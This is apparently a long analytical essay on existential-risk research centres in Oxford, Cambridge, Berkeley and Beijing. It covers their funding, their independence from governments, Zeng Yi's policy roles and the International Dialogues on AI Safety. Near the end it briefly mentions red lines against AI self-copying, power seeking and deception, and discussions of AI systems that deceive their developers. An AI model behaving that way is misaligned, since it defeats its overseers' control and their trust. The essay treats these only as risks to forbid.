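Cremer and Kemp made the best-known criticism of the field's dependence on donors while working in it, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER. They argue that one set of moral beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates research on existential risk. It combines transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which can put the far future ahead of people alive today.

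These beliefs affect what counts as a danger. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would fall into the same broad category as one that died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject that comparison.

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the beliefs are unusual. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey measures what the general public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp call for much more research on that.

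Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's funding, because the donors are as unrepresentative as the beliefs. They name Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, as well as Vitalik Buterin, a billionaire who supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn also co-founded CSER, and Musk sat on its advisory board. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. Cremer and Kemp think it dangerous for such a small group to have so much influence over decisions about everyone's survival. In a later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they add that the dominant approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

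One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by FHI's Toby Ord. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of measures to delay or stop it. Researchers in the same field are more willing to recommend bans on dangerous biological experiments. Cremer and Kemp suggest this may be because advanced AI is part of the future techno-utopians want, while dangerous viruses are not.

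The question is fair, but the example does not establish that donors influenced Ord's advice. He may have thought that a ban on AI could not work, although Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing argument for treating the two technologies differently. Donors from the technology industry have also not always prevented calls for restraint. The Future of Life Institute, which received early money from Musk, organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

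The order of events also counts against the idea that donors bought FHI's views. Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in 2002, and FHI had turned towards AI by 2011, five years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Sandberg says funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. The ideas attracted the donors, whose money then helped people who held those ideas to hire and train others. Rival approaches may have stayed small because they found no comparable donor. This weaker argument is more plausible and does not assume bad faith.

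Donors may also influence researchers who merely fear losing their support. When the paper came out, Cremer said that some reviewers, including senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. No donor is known to have threatened them. If scholars keep quiet because they expect a penalty, the effect on the field is much the same whether or not the donor would have imposed one. An anonymous survey of researchers could measure how common such silence is.

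### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Some reviewers denied that a techno-utopian approach exists or dominates the field, and said the field already welcomed criticism. There is some support for the claim that it welcomed criticism, since Cremer and Kemp both worked at centres that depended on the donors they criticised. Kemp had also led the horizon scan that listed philanthropists' growing power over the life sciences as an issue to watch. But researchers with less secure positions might not take the same risk.

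A more philosophical reply is that people with different values specialise. Longtermists are overrepresented in extinction research, but people with other moral views dominate most other kinds of charity and research, and everyone may benefit from the division of labour. This works well for a specialised academic subject, but less well when the specialists advise governments on policies that would bind everyone, such as the extensive surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as protection against dangerous technologies.

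Other critics accept a larger role for the public in governing dangerous technologies but not in awarding grants. A donor looking for neglected causes has to back some projects that most people would reject, in the hope that a few will succeed. Ordinary academic funders, for example, would probably not have started FHI. That is a reason to have some adventurous donors, but it does not explain why a field should depend so heavily on one. Several such donors with different values could take as many chances, and researchers could more safely offend any one of them.

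A prominent longtermist responded to the paper by offering to help fund further criticism of longtermism. The offer was generous, but it would leave critics dependent on money from the people they criticised. Cremer has called for larger changes, including breaking up the biggest funding bodies and protecting whistle-blowers.

Cremer and Kemp mainly propose less drastic changes. They would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are desirable, so that people with different values could use the same risk assessments. They would also let representative groups of citizens discuss the policies researchers propose. One commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could ask such a group to divide its budget for existential risk, then compare the result with its own choices. The group would need to hear from critics as well as Open Philanthropy's staff, or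 it might repeat the staff's advice.

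## How far each centre is independent of the state

A publicly funded centre may still be free to criticise the government, and a privately funded one may depend on the government in other ways. Independence depends on who can close the centre or choose its head, what official posts its researchers hold, and who decides what they study. The strongest evidence of independence is that researchers have publicly opposed their own government, but silence is hard to interpret, because researchers who never criticise the government may be afraid to or may agree with it.

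### Who can close a centre

The ethics centre is part of the Institute of Automation, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and appoints the heads of its institutes. The Institute could presumably close the ethics centre or replace Zeng as its director without asking anyone outside the Academy. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng, all seven research fellows and the academic secretary hold posts at the Institute, so Zeng's colleagues could hardly carry on without its consent.

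Liu Chao Lab, a Beijing Normal University group in the same field, describes Beijing-AISI as a "new type of research and development institution" supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Chinese officials use that label for research bodies with more freedom over hiring and funding than older state institutes. Such a body can be a public institution, a non-profit or a company, so Beijing-AISI's legal form is unclear from the label. It is also unclear whether the bureau appoints the dean and approves the budget or only reviews the institute's work from time to time.

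The choice of supervisor matters because the bureau is also responsible for developing the city's industry. CSER's researchers have criticised Japan's nuclear authorities for having a similar double role when the Fukushima accident happened. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing-AISI is not a regulator, but if it found a serious fault in a local company's model, it would be reporting to officials who want that company to succeed.

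The long-term centre's legal form is the least clear. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* calls it a "Beijing-based research organization" run by Zeng, which could describe a registered non-profit, a project of his laboratory or a name that he and his colleagues share. Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* lists him as founding director of both the long-term centre and Beijing-AISI but gives no host for either. Zeng could drop the centre whenever he liked if it is only a name, but if it is a registered organisation it may have its own supervisor. In both cases, nearly all its known researchers also belong to the Institute's laboratory, so the Institute could probably stop most of the centre's work by assigning them other work.

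Oxford and Cambridge are self-governing corporations. They receive public money and answer to a state regulator, but British ministers do not appoint their vice-chancellors or decide which research centres they keep. Neither Sandberg nor Ough attributes Oxford's closure of FHI to the government. FHI was thus quite independent of the state, but this did not protect it from its own faculty.

Berkeley is closer to government than the English universities are. It belongs to the University of California, a state university governed by 26 regents, and California's governor appoints 18 of them. Most regents serve twelve years, which makes it hard for one governor to replace them quickly. Tenured professors such as Russell are also difficult to dismiss. The federal government has no such role, but it can withhold research money. In 2025 it suspended hundreds of millions of dollars in grants to the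 university's Los Angeles campus during a civil-rights dispute, and a federal judge later ordered it to restore most of them.

California and Beijing therefore both have a chain of appointments that leads from the government to the centre, but the people in the chain have different duties. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and that research directions therefore stay in line with national objectives. They are describing universities, but an institute of the national academy is unlikely to have more freedom. A regent of the University of California may be a friend of the governor but has no comparable duty to keep research in line with the governor's programme. A researcher or university there that the government punishes can also go to court with some hope of winning.

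### Official posts

Zeng holds an unusually large number of advisory posts. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his laboratory's software project, includes these Chinese ones:

| Body | Zeng's role | Since |
|---|---|---|
| National AI governance committee, Ministry of Science and Technology | Member | 2019 |
| AI committee of the national committee on science and technology ethics | Board member | 2020 |
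| China's National Commission for UNESCO | Consultation expert | 2020 |
| The Academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI | Chair | 2021 |
| AI governance committee, Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Deputy chair | 2021 |
| AI committee, World Internet Conference | Co-chair | 2024 |

Both Zeng's own account and RAI UK list the two national committees. The industry alliance includes the main Chinese AI companies and takes guidance from the industry ministry.

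The seat on the governance committee is probably the most important. Singer and colleagues call the committee a high-level body that helps shape China's AI policies. In 2021 it published ethical norms, including one that AI must always remain under human control. Its members advise and do not make law, but Zeng told TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees".

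His foreign and international posts suggest more independence. He has advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and he joined the advisory council of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in 2021. From 2018 to 2021 he also advised a Cambridge project on the risks of artificial general intelligence. These posts give him a reputation that no Chinese ministry can take away, but they also make him more useful to the government as a representative. He told TIME that he felt a duty to let the world know that Chinese scientists and policymakers "are really having similar ideas". That sense of duty may make him reluctant to tell foreigners where Chinese policymakers are wrong, even if nobody has asked him to keep quiet.

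Western researchers advise their governments too. Toby Ord of FHI has advised the British prime minister's office, and some CSER researchers have worked inside government agencies. Jade Leung, who helped to build FHI's AI governance team, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI. As an official, she has to follow government policy in public, which she did not have to do at Oxford. Her former colleagues are still free to criticise the institute, but they might hesitate because a friend helps to run it or because they might want to work there.

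Some official posts leave their holders largely independent. CSER co-founder Martin Rees has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 without belonging to a party. He holds the seat for life, so he can speak and vote against the government without losing it. By contrast, a ministry can usually drop a committee member whose advice it dislikes. The number of official posts is therefore a poor measure of dependence unless we also know who can remove the people holding them.

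Posts can also connect a researcher to a foreign government. The *Academic Committee* page of Tsinghua University's institute on AI governance lists Russell alongside senior Chinese scientists. The seat gives him contact with people who advise Beijing, but he does not depend on them for his salary or laboratory.

### Who sets the topics

China's national aims are broad enough to leave researchers a good deal of choice. Singer and colleagues describe academics as the main channel through which new policy ideas reach the government, and say that some advise senior Party leaders. On this account, a professor may bring in an idea from abroad, connect it with something the leadership already wants, and hope that officials adopt it.

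Liu Chao Lab's description of its work includes "strategic and forward-looking research" on the long-term risks of AI, participation in national strategies and support for industry self-regulation. It also aims to amplify "China's voice". Beijing-AISI's description lists monitoring risks, testing models and developing safe foundation models. A city that wants a successful AI industry can use all of this work. Research into whether the police should have certain AI systems at all would be harder to fit in, and neither description mentions it.

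Some of the vocabulary seems to have come from Zeng. He directs another city-backed body, led by the Institute of Automation, which Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* presents as part of Beijing's plan for AI safety governance. According to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*, the body aims to control the risks of superintelligence and guide it towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". Zeng was writing about harmony between people and future AI in 2018, so the city did not have to impose this topic on him, and he may well have persuaded the city to pay attention to it. "Harmony" also suits the government, which has used the word as a political slogan since the 2000s.

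The centres in Beijing also publish ideas that differ from official ones. The 2021 norms put AI under human control in all cases, and China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that regulation should take a "people-centred approach". That same year, Zeng and two colleagues proposed in the long-term centre's name that people and superintelligent machines should one day draft laws together. The proposal departs from the position of a committee on which Zeng sits, but it concerns machines that do not exist and requires no ministry to change its current work. Researchers appear to have more freedom on distant questions, such as those the long-term centre studies, than on current ones.

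Western governments have less influence over what the three university centres study, mainly because they have funded so little of the work. Exceptions include FHI's early European project and the funding Russell's group received from the American military agency DARPA. For now, researchers at CHAI and CSER have more reason to worry about the views of foundations than those of ministers. A government that became a major donor could steer these centres by choosing what to fund, as Open Philanthropy has done.

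### Zeng at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Britain, which held the presidency that month, convened it and invited two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), includes both Zeng's speech and the Chinese government's statement, so the two can be compared.

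| Subject | Zeng | China's ambassador | American representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A risk in both the near and the long term | Not mentioned, but warned of risks "beyond human control" | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans must always make the final decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Role of the UN | Must be central | Should coordinate | Welcomed its work, and promoted an American declaration on military AI |
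| AI as a tool of repression | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No state should use AI to censor or repress people |
| Barriers to technology | Not mentioned | Accused "certain developed countries" of seeking hegemony | Not mentioned |

Zeng introduced his speech as his "personal view", and it differed from the ambassador's. He went further on extinction and nuclear weapons, and he proposed a Council working group on AI, while the ambassador suggested only that the Council could study the effects of AI on conflicts. Zeng also left out the ambassador's complaint about developed countries and technological barriers, which would have been the obvious point to repeat if he had been there simply to support the Chinese delegation.

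But the extinction warning did not challenge Beijing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had already told the meeting that AI's own creators were warning of existential risks. The ambassador thanked Zeng and called the experts' insights helpful. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, contains a slightly different version of the speech, with a note that *Global Times* printed it the next day. *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group and would not have printed an attack on government policy.

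Official language has since moved towards Zeng's. Singer and colleagues report that China's ambassador to Washington compared AI to Pandora's box in March 2025, and that the Party's leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a study session a month later. In 2023, then, Zeng was ahead of his government but not opposed to it. His speech is good evidence that he could say something alarming before officials did, but little evidence that he could say something they did not want to hear.

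Zeng also named no Chinese policy in the speech. He asked for human control of all AI-enabled weapons, which would include China's, but did not mention the Chinese armed forces. He did not criticise the United States or any other country by name. Speakers at the Security Council often avoid naming countries, and Clark, who warned at length about the power of private companies, did not criticise American policy either.

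### Signatures, red lines and test scores

MIRI records that Zeng signed two well-known appeals in 2023. The Center for AI Safety lists his post at the Institute of Automation, not the long-term centre, with his signature on the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was willing to attach a state institute's name to a warning about extinction, although a signatory's affiliation does not mean that the employer agrees.

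Zeng's signature on the call to pause training of the most powerful AI systems looks bolder, because a pause would slow an industry the government wants to grow. But in March 2023 no Chinese company had a system as powerful as GPT-4, so a six-month pause on anything stronger would have affected OpenAI and its American competitors first and given Chinese companies time to catch up. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* describes several other Chinese signatories, one of whom feared that people had only a couple of years left before AI outgrew them.

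Zeng's later statements are stronger evidence of independence. He said at the time that six months would be too short, and a longer pause would eventually have affected Chinese companies too. In 2026 he wrote in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, that it would be better for now to slow down the development of superintelligence. Chinese models had become far more competitive by then, and Singer and colleagues describe innovation and economic growth as the leadership's immediate priority. His advice therefore goes against something the government wants, even if it is addressed to the whole world. Its publication in a state newspaper suggests that the state allows more debate on this subject than an outsider might expect.

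The red line on mass surveillance is more sensitive. According to TIME's profile of Zeng, China's use of AI for mass surveillance and the persecution of minorities has limited cooperation with the United States. The red-lines paper, which has authors at the Institute of Automation, would forbid the use of AI to monitor whole populations without their consent. On a plain reading, this rules out some of what the Chinese state is accused of doing. But the paper does not apply the rule to China or any other country, and governments could avoid it by claiming consent. China had also accepted UNESCO's similar prohibition in 2021, so the researchers were repeating a commitment their government had already made on paper.

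Zeng has come closer to criticising particular practices in China. In slides from late 2020, he objected to emotion-reading systems in classrooms and to the software that sets the pace for Chinese couriers. He was criticising schools and companies rather than a policy that the state was defending, and both criticisms agreed with the direction of official policy. The education ministry had said in 2019 that it would restrict facial recognition in schools, and China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021.

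The safety tests that the laboratory published in 2026 are a better sign of independence. Chinese models, including one from DeepSeek, had the worst results in several of them. DeepSeek is a source of national pride, and its chief executive has met President Xi Jinping. An institute that existed only to make China look good would have left those results out or tested only foreign models. Still, publishing a poor score for a company is easier than saying that a ministry was wrong to let the company release the model.

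None of these acts openly opposes a named Chinese policy. Most concern AI in general, and Zeng's more specific views on international policy often match his government's. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), Zeng argues for a framework with the UN as its main channel, and also wants countries to prepare for existential risks. In a lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he called the UN the only legitimate body that represents all countries fairly, and said that the data used by AI systems should stay in their country of origin. Beijing also favours UN leadership and national control of data. This agreement does not prove that Zeng is following orders, because he has advised several UN bodies and many people in poorer countries hold the same opinions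 for their own reasons.

### Opposition in the West

Russell has opposed his own government more directly. He has campaigned for years for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. In 2017 he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that kill people their owners have selected, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at a UN meeting in Geneva. The United States has resisted such a treaty. At the Security Council in 2023, the American representative asked countries to endorse a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI, while Guterres wanted a legally binding ban on weapons that work without human control.

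DARPA had funded Russell's group by 2016, so he criticised the policy of a department that had paid for some of his research. He kept his chair and his centre. His criticism showed more independence than anything described above from Beijing, because he publicly rejected his government's settled position on weapons his own country might build. At the Security Council, Zeng said that AI should not make life-and-death decisions and that the world had not yet reached a sufficient consensus on these weapons. China's ambassador also said that autonomous machine killing must not occur. Zeng's position was close to Russell's, but it did not conflict with his government's statement.

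The difference partly reflects what each government happened to say. A scientist who opposes autonomous weapons will clash with Washington more often than with Beijing, at least in public debates, because Beijing has expressed support for some kind of ban. It would be better to compare what Russell says about American weapons with what a Chinese researcher says about domestic surveillance or censorship, where the Chinese government has a large programme to defend. The red-lines paper discusses surveillance only in general terms.

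Western researchers also often prefer general demands. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Its signatories included Russell and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement called for a very large change in public spending but singled out no government, so Chinese and American professors could sign it together.

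FHI and CSER generally tried to persuade governments instead of campaigning against them. CSER's recommendations on computer chips, for example, told officials what they could regulate and why it would work. A group that wants officials to take its next report seriously has a reason to be polite about their last decision. The law lets British academics oppose a minister without much fear for their jobs, but they still have this reason for restraint.

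### A limit on speech or a way in

One reading of Zeng's position is that it limits what he can say. His salary, laboratory, committee seats and the supervisor of his newest institute are all connected to the state, and he can know which subjects are risky without being told. On this reading, the extinction warnings are safe because they describe a future danger that threatens every country equally, and they make China look responsible abroad. Singer and colleagues give this reading some support. They think the government backs the national AI safety network largely to take part in international discussions, and they point out that the network has few domestic functions.

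The same facts can also be read as signs of access to policymakers. In China, an outsider who denounces the government's AI policy is unlikely to change it, while a member of the national governance committee can object to a draft before it becomes a rule. If Zeng has done so, the public would probably never know, because such advice usually stays private. Experts may have to stay silent in public to be able to speak frankly in meetings. Singer and colleagues call Chinese experts who promote AI safety from inside the system "policy entrepreneurs", and regard the creation of the network as a significant victory for them.

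Zeng's connections did not make his own institute, Beijing-AISI, the national AI safety institute. He announced a Chinese AI safety network in June 2024, and in a speech at the UN in September he showed a slide that included a national research network as a rough equivalent of the foreign safety institutes. Beijing-AISI opened the same month, when several Chinese groups seemed to be competing for the national role. The official network of February 2025 included the Institute of Automation, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that Beijing-AISI was not among its eight members. Zeng himself is one of the network's prominent experts.

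Singer and colleagues also argue that ideas about safety spread across borders when they complement a country's interests rather than challenge them. If they are right, the two readings are hard to separate, because advisers keep their access by choosing ideas that the government can use. This approach works well for measures that nearly every government wants, such as testing whether models can help with chemical weapons, but badly when safety requires the government to give up a profitable model, a military system or a surveillance programme, for example.

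According to Liu Chao Lab (2025), Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a research network with a joint statement that researchers should keep a neutral, responsible and long-term view and also take part in policymaking. Researchers can do both as long as the evidence supports the policy. When it doesn't, neutrality requires them to say so, but those involved in policymaking may prefer to wait for a better moment. British advisers face the same choice, but they can resign and explain why in a newspaper at less personal risk.

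A harder test of Beijing-AISI's independence would be a dangerous result that affects a current decision. Suppose its researchers found, a week before release, that a Beijing company's new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. They could tell the company and the city bureau privately, and the bureau could delay the release faster than any public campaign would. But if the bureau allowed the release, the researchers would have to decide whether to publish against the wishes of the body that supervises them. The published descriptions of the institute do not specify who would make the final decision.

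## What the Beijing and Western centres have done together

Most of the cooperation between the centres has depended on a few people who know one another. Zeng has worked since at least 2019 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, CSER's founding executive director. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (the ethics centre) lists Ó hÉigeartaigh among its five collaborating fellows, all at foreign universities. The others include the philosopher Vincent Müller, who once worked at FHI, and Danit Gal of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is now part of the same Cambridge institute as CSER.

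The title "collaborating fellow" does not indicate how much work the fellows do. The ethics centre still lists Müller in Eindhoven, although a report that he and Zeng both contributed to in 2025 lists him at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. None of the five fellows is from CHAI, which has had contact with Zeng mainly through larger meetings of scientists.

### The China-UK centre

The ethics centre lists the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance among its international efforts. *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), a founding note from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, set out plans to compare ethical principles from around the world and to build technical models of safe and ethical AI.

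Zeng and Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, launched the China-UK centre in Beijing on 4 November 2019. Price exchanged a memorandum with a vice-president of the Institute of Automation, and officials from the British embassy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology attended. Price signed up the Leverhulme Centre, which he then directed, rather than CSER. The China-UK centre is therefore connected to CSER through Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now co-directs the centre with Zeng.

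The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists seven highlights of the cooperation: three workshops, two talks, a series of translations and one paper. One of the workshops took place in July 2019, before the launch, and another was a policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to which Zeng and Price contributed. The list includes no joint technical work, although that was half the original plan. All six of the China-UK centre's research fellows work at the Institute of Automation, so Cambridge seems to have supplied directors, speakers and co-authors but few other staff.

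The latest highlights date from 2021, but Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired another workshop on 9 December 2022. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), the speakers included a Brazilian diplomat, the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics and a UNESCO official from Beijing. They discussed which uses of AI are riskiest and how governments' priorities differ. The recordings are on the long-term centre's YouTube channel, which makes the series one of its few visible activities.

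*Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, which the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of British research, credits the China-UK centre with a "significant influence" on the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. The foundation was putting resources into similar collaborations between the two countries, and its chief executive supplied a supporting statement. Such submissions help decide how much public money a university receives, so Cambridge had a reason to describe the young centre's influence generously.

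### The case for blaming misunderstanding

The most substantial result of the cooperation is the joint paper *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). Zeng is one of its five authors, who came from Cambridge and Beijing. They drew on the July 2019 workshop, which brought together scholars from Britain, China and Japan. They claim that misunderstandings cause more of the mistrust between East Asia and the West than people think, and that deep conflicts of value cause less.

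One of their examples is a phrase in China's 2017 national AI plan. On their reading, China aimed to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, but some translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries by 2030. A better translation might have made him less alarmed, but he would still have had reason for alarm, because the plan also calls for China's AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030.

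Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues take another example from China's social credit system, which Western writers often describe as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. They cite scholars who found a patchwork of separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores. On privacy, they say that Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West and overlook how much European law differs. Western observers may not know that China banned 100 apps in November 2019 for mishandling personal data.

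These examples show that both sides misunderstand each other, but not how much of their mistrust comes from misunderstanding. Researchers could test this by correcting such errors for one group of people but not for another, then comparing how much each group trusts the other country. Better information might reduce trust. The paper's list of reasons for mistrust includes the use of AI to track the Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, and an American who learned more about that might well become more worried. The app bans restrain companies, so they are weak evidence about how the Chinese state treats personal data.

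Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are real, for example about the relationship between the individual and the state. They argue that people can still agree on practical rules for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Buddhist and Western philosophers, for instance, have very different ideas of the person but can support the same human rights. Wong objects that rules reached in this way may be too thin to have any moral content. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is stronger when several traditions independently justify it. That is plausible for a specific rule, but everyone can accept a rule against "unfair" AI because each side can read its own idea of fairness into it.

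They also mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement between countries with different ethical traditions. It is an awkward example because no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Those states understood the treaty and judged it to be against their interests.

### When interests conflict

States may understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. Suppose two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one of them.

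| | The other state is careful | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

If a state thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will be careful, being careful is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. So it will be careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that misjudge each other can end up in a race that neither wants, and anything that raises *p*, such as better translations or regular meetings, could prevent it.

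Suppose that racing alone brings a decisive advantage, worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*, so even complete trust would not stop the race. The states would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to inspections and penalties.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues anticipated this objection but left most of it to later research. They replied briefly that networks of experts have influenced powerful states before. Arms control specialists gave American and Soviet officials a shared understanding of nuclear danger, and ecologists helped governments coordinate to protect the ozone layer. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point in Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, citing the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War.

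The paper also describes the campaign against autonomous weapons, which is less encouraging. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, while China wanted to ban the weapons' use but not their development. Experts can correct a government that wrongly thinks it would gain by racing, but their arguments are much weaker when it really would gain.

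The paper's proposals are modest enough for academics to carry out themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend joint studies of what people in different cultures hope and fear from AI, translations of important documents, conferences that alternate between continents, and exchanges of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh started their translation series in 2021 and continued the workshops. The China-UK centre does not list an exchange programme or a joint study of hopes and fears among its highlights.

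### A report for the World Internet Conference

In December 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh were both named on a more official document, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The group produced it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual conference run by the Chinese government. Zeng co-chairs the organisation's AI committee.

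The list of contributors appears to name Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the two co-leads. Müller is one of several dozen experts, alongside employees of Alibaba, Tencent and China's large telecommunications companies. None of the 14 people in the writing group is from Cambridge, and seven of them, including Zeng, are on the ethics centre's team page. It is unclear how much of the text Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or whether he agrees with all of it.

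Zeng and colleagues propose a global system for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre, and look for models in four other fields:

| Body | Field | What AI governance could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear safety | Inspections combined with technical help |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Climate | Regular scientific assessments |
| World Trade Organization | Trade | Binding settlement of disputes |
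| World Health Organization | Epidemics | Duties to report emergencies |

They describe these bodies favourably. But even a binding system depends on the continued consent of powerful states. The World Trade Organization's appeal court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence that the need is urgent. The figures come from a monitor that collects incidents from news reports, so some of the increase may reflect growing press interest in AI.

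The 2025 report is more partisan than the 2020 paper, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng and their co-authors listed controversial uses of AI in both the United States and China, including American immigration control and the tracking of Uighurs. The report's opening chapter accuses "some countries" of seeking advantage through "export controls and technological blockades". China's ambassador made the same complaint at the Security Council in 2023, when Zeng left it out of his own speech. The chapter also gives Chinese regulations as examples of how to reduce risk, and the preface repeats the Chinese government's phrase about "a community with a shared future for humankind".

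Zeng and colleagues also list economic interests and geopolitical tensions among the forces that divide countries. This is closer to the main objection to the 2020 paper, which emphasises misunderstanding. Better translation would not have settled the dispute over US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which had been in place for three years by the end of 2025.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

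CHAI and Zeng have met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). CHAI helped to organise the first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, with the research organisation FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Russell convened it with three other scientists, two of them from Tsinghua University. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records who signed the statements from the first three meetings:

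| Signatory | Connection | Near Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Director of both Beijing centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Founder of CHAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Formerly at CHAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toby Ord | Longtime FHI researcher | No | Yes | No |

Nobody on the page lists CSER as an affiliation. The signatories have always included people from outside academia. In Beijing they included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two Chinese companies that build large AI models.

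According to *AI Safety in China*, the IDAIS meeting in Beijing produced the five red lines, which 24 experts signed. They concern self-copying, undue power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, whom the organisers describe as enthusiastic.

The statement is a good example of the overlapping consensus that the 2020 paper recommended. People who disagree about the value of advanced AI could all sign it, partly because some of its wording is vague. They did not have to agree on when an increase in an AI's power is "undue", and this is Wong's objection to thin rules. The line on copying is more definite. It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, and it requires explicit human approval. Zeng signed the list, though he and his colleagues at the long-term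 centre later called it "somewhat ad hoc".

At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed agreements between states on handling AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive their developers and asked for red lines that an international body could help verify. Russell attended both meetings and the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level capabilities for cyberattacks within a year.

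It is less certain that Zeng still takes part. Tsinghua's account of the London meeting does not name him, but it names only a few of the participants. FAR.AI's record of who signed in Shanghai is too incomplete to show whether he did.

### The 2025 call for red lines

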